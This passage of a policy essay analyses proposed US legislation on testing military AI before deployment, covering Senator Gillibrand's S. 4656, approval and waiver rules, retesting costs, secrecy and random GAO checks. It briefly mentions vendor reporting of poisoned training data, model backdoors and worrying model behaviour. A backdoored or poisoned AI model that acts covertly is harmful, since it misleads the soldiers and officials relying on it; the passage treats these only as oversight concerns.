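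The main disputes were over total spending and the conflict with Iran, not AI. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected the act and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", so these disputes could delay the AI provisions. If the outgoing Congress does not finish the bills before its term ends in early January 2027, they lapse and the new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, has to start again.

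### S. 4656 and approval before deployment

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, would make testing a condition of use. She introduced it on 2 June 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Armed Services Committee. It faces the same January deadline, but its text could still become law as part of a defence act, as the 2023 study requirement did.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require the Pentagon to designate some uses of AI as "high-consequence". Autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting and certain cyber operations would qualify automatically. Before deployment, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to determine in writing that the department had done the required work. That work includes realistic developmental and operational tests, "including adversarial conditions where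 feasible", a record of known failure modes, a fallback procedure, logs and continuous monitoring.

The bill might cover the scout drone. Its crews may not use the boxes to aim weapons, but if their reports go to the artillery, the drone supports lethal targeting. Coverage of the logistics assistant is less certain. The bill's definitions mention "mission-critical logistics", but the list of compulsory categories leaves it out, so the Secretary would probably have to add it.

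Congress would get 15 days' notice with a summary of the tests. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could instead give notice up to 48 hours after deployment. The duty applies only to the "initial operational deployment of a category", which leaves a large gap. Once the Pentagon has given notice of its first target-recommendation tool, it could argue that the next 20 belong to the same category.

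The bill also does not specify whether a retrained model is still the same "application" covered by the written finding. For the few autonomous weapons the bill permits, the Secretary would have to disclose substantial changes to the algorithm, mission or expected countermeasures since the last certification, but there is no equivalent rule for other high-consequence AI.

Suppliers of the most powerful models would have to report stolen model weights or poisoned data within 72 hours, and a newly found backdoor or worrying model behaviour within seven days. This would help testers a great deal, since vendors often learn of such problems long before their customers do.

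Besides requiring tests, the bill would ban most autonomous weapons unless Congress approved each one by joint resolution, and each approval would expire after three years. Someone could support requiring tests before deployment without supporting the ban. Combining them probably makes the testing rules harder to pass, because opponents of the ban will vote against the whole bill.

### Drafting a duty

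A drafter who wanted to learn from this record might write something like the following clause, which is invented:

> A unit may use a high-consequence AI application in operations only after testers outside the programme have tried to make that version fail under the conditions in which the unit will use it, and a senior official has accepted the residual risk in writing. The approval ends after one year, or when the model, the sensors or the area of operations changes. A shorter repeat test may renew it. The Deputy Secretary may suspend this rule for up to 90 days, but must give the defence committees the reasons within seven days.

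The clause creates a recurring duty for each system. A single study is still better for some questions that don't need monthly review, such as whether the Pentagon has enough test ranges. Section 1545 was reasonable as a study of this kind, but an official in 2026 could not have used it to decide whether to trust a model from that year.

Making the test a condition of use also means that a missed deadline hurts the programme itself. If the Pentagon sends Congress a report a year late, the committees may complain, but the programme carries on. If a drone has no approval, the programme manager cannot deliver it, and so has a strong reason to finish the testing. Congress has used a milder version of this method. Section 1509 of the fiscal 2026 act limits funding for a large command-and-control initiative until the Secretary supplies a framework for its investments, according to the Congressional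 Research Service. A similar limit on the AI officer's budget might have produced the vulnerability study on time, but the work might have been rushed.

The law needs a clear definition of "high-consequence", or every programme will claim that its own system is low-consequence. The Gillibrand bill sorts systems by use, which is better than counting users, as Section 1533 does. The bill would be better still with a rule for doubtful cases, such as treating a system as high-consequence if a wrong output could plausibly lead to someone's death before a person notices the error. The drone meets that test, because a convoy may drive into a valley that the crew has reported clear.

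None of the enacted provisions requires an AI system's testers to be independent of the people who want it. The operational test office is the natural choice for an independent tester, but after the staff cuts described earlier it could not examine every small drone. It could approve the test plan and leave the flight tests to the armed services' test agencies, which already do such work. Congress has taken a small step to protect the people needed by barring the Secretary from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests without first giving Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 act.

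The rule on retesting should depend on an indisputable fact, such as whether the model file's fingerprint has changed, and not on words like "material" or "substantial". Such a strict rule would also require retesting after harmless changes, so the clause allows a shorter test. The House draft's register of versions would provide the necessary record, but only for shared platforms, so a drafter would have to extend it to models on weapons and drones.

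The cost of testing depends heavily on this rule. Suppose a full red-team test of the drone costs $300,000, a short repeat test costs $20,000, and the contractor retrains the model every month. A full test of every version would cost $3.6 million a year. A short test of every version plus two full tests would cost $840,000. If the money comes out of the programme's own budget, testing competes with new features for funding, and the manager will look for reasons to skip tests. A separate fund avoids that, but Congress has to appropriate money for it every year, which an authorisation act alone does not do. The House draft might lower the cost a little by making the Pentagon list every test facility it could use, including those of universities and companies, and by allowing regional test centres.

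The rule needs some power of waiver, because a war may begin before the tests end. The law on autonomous weapons already requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a further notice whenever a waiver lasts longer than planned, since an open-ended one could otherwise run for years without attention. The 90-day limit in the clause has the same purpose. The Gillibrand bill contains no waiver of its testing requirements, but it may not be stricter. Its requirements apply only "as appropriate to the application", so an official in a hurry could find that very little testing is appropriate, which would attract less notice than a waiver.

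### Delay, secrecy and paperwork

A legal condition will sometimes keep a good system from soldiers who need it, and the calculation in the previous section shows that the delay can do more harm than the fault. Drafters can reduce this harm by limiting the condition to systems whose failures are hard to notice, and by allowing partial use in the meantime. Fifteen days' notice to Congress adds little time to a test programme that takes months, but it would significantly delay a software update that has to go out in two days because the enemy has changed its jamming. An urgent update therefore needs either a short test or a waiver.

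A more serious worry is that published results will help the enemy. An enemy commander who read that the drone misses 30% of vehicles just after dawn would know when to move. Section 1545's format, an unclassified report with a classified annex, addresses part of the problem. The public part could state how many systems the Pentagon has assessed, how many failed and how many are operating under a waiver, without naming any weakness. The House draft would have the Pentagon send Congress similar counts of incidents every year, but it doesn't require publication either. Even totals can reveal too much if a group contains only one drone, but the Pentagon could combine small groups or delay publication until it has repaired the fault. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because an enemy that recovers a crashed drone can find the weakness itself. Friendly units that haven't seen the annex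 may also keep flying the drone at dawn without knowing about the weakness.

Programmes can also comply with a law in name only. A contractor could fly past ten tanks painted in the colours that the model recognises most reliably and call this an adversarial test, and a busy official could sign off on the result. Basumallik and colleagues expect a similar problem if the senior members of the AI committee lose interest, and they recommend that Congress maintain pressure through letters, hearings and requests for briefings. That works for one committee, but members of Congress cannot follow hundreds of test reports.

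Random checks would expose more programmes to scrutiny. Suppose GAO reran a random tenth of assessments, with its own testers and the version of each system that troops are using. A programme that filed five superficial assessments would have about a 41% chance of GAO rechecking at least one, and a programme that filed 20 would have about an 88% chance. GAO may lack the specialists and secure rooms this would require. The checks would also work only if failing one had consequences, such as suspending the system's approval until independent testers repeat the assessment.
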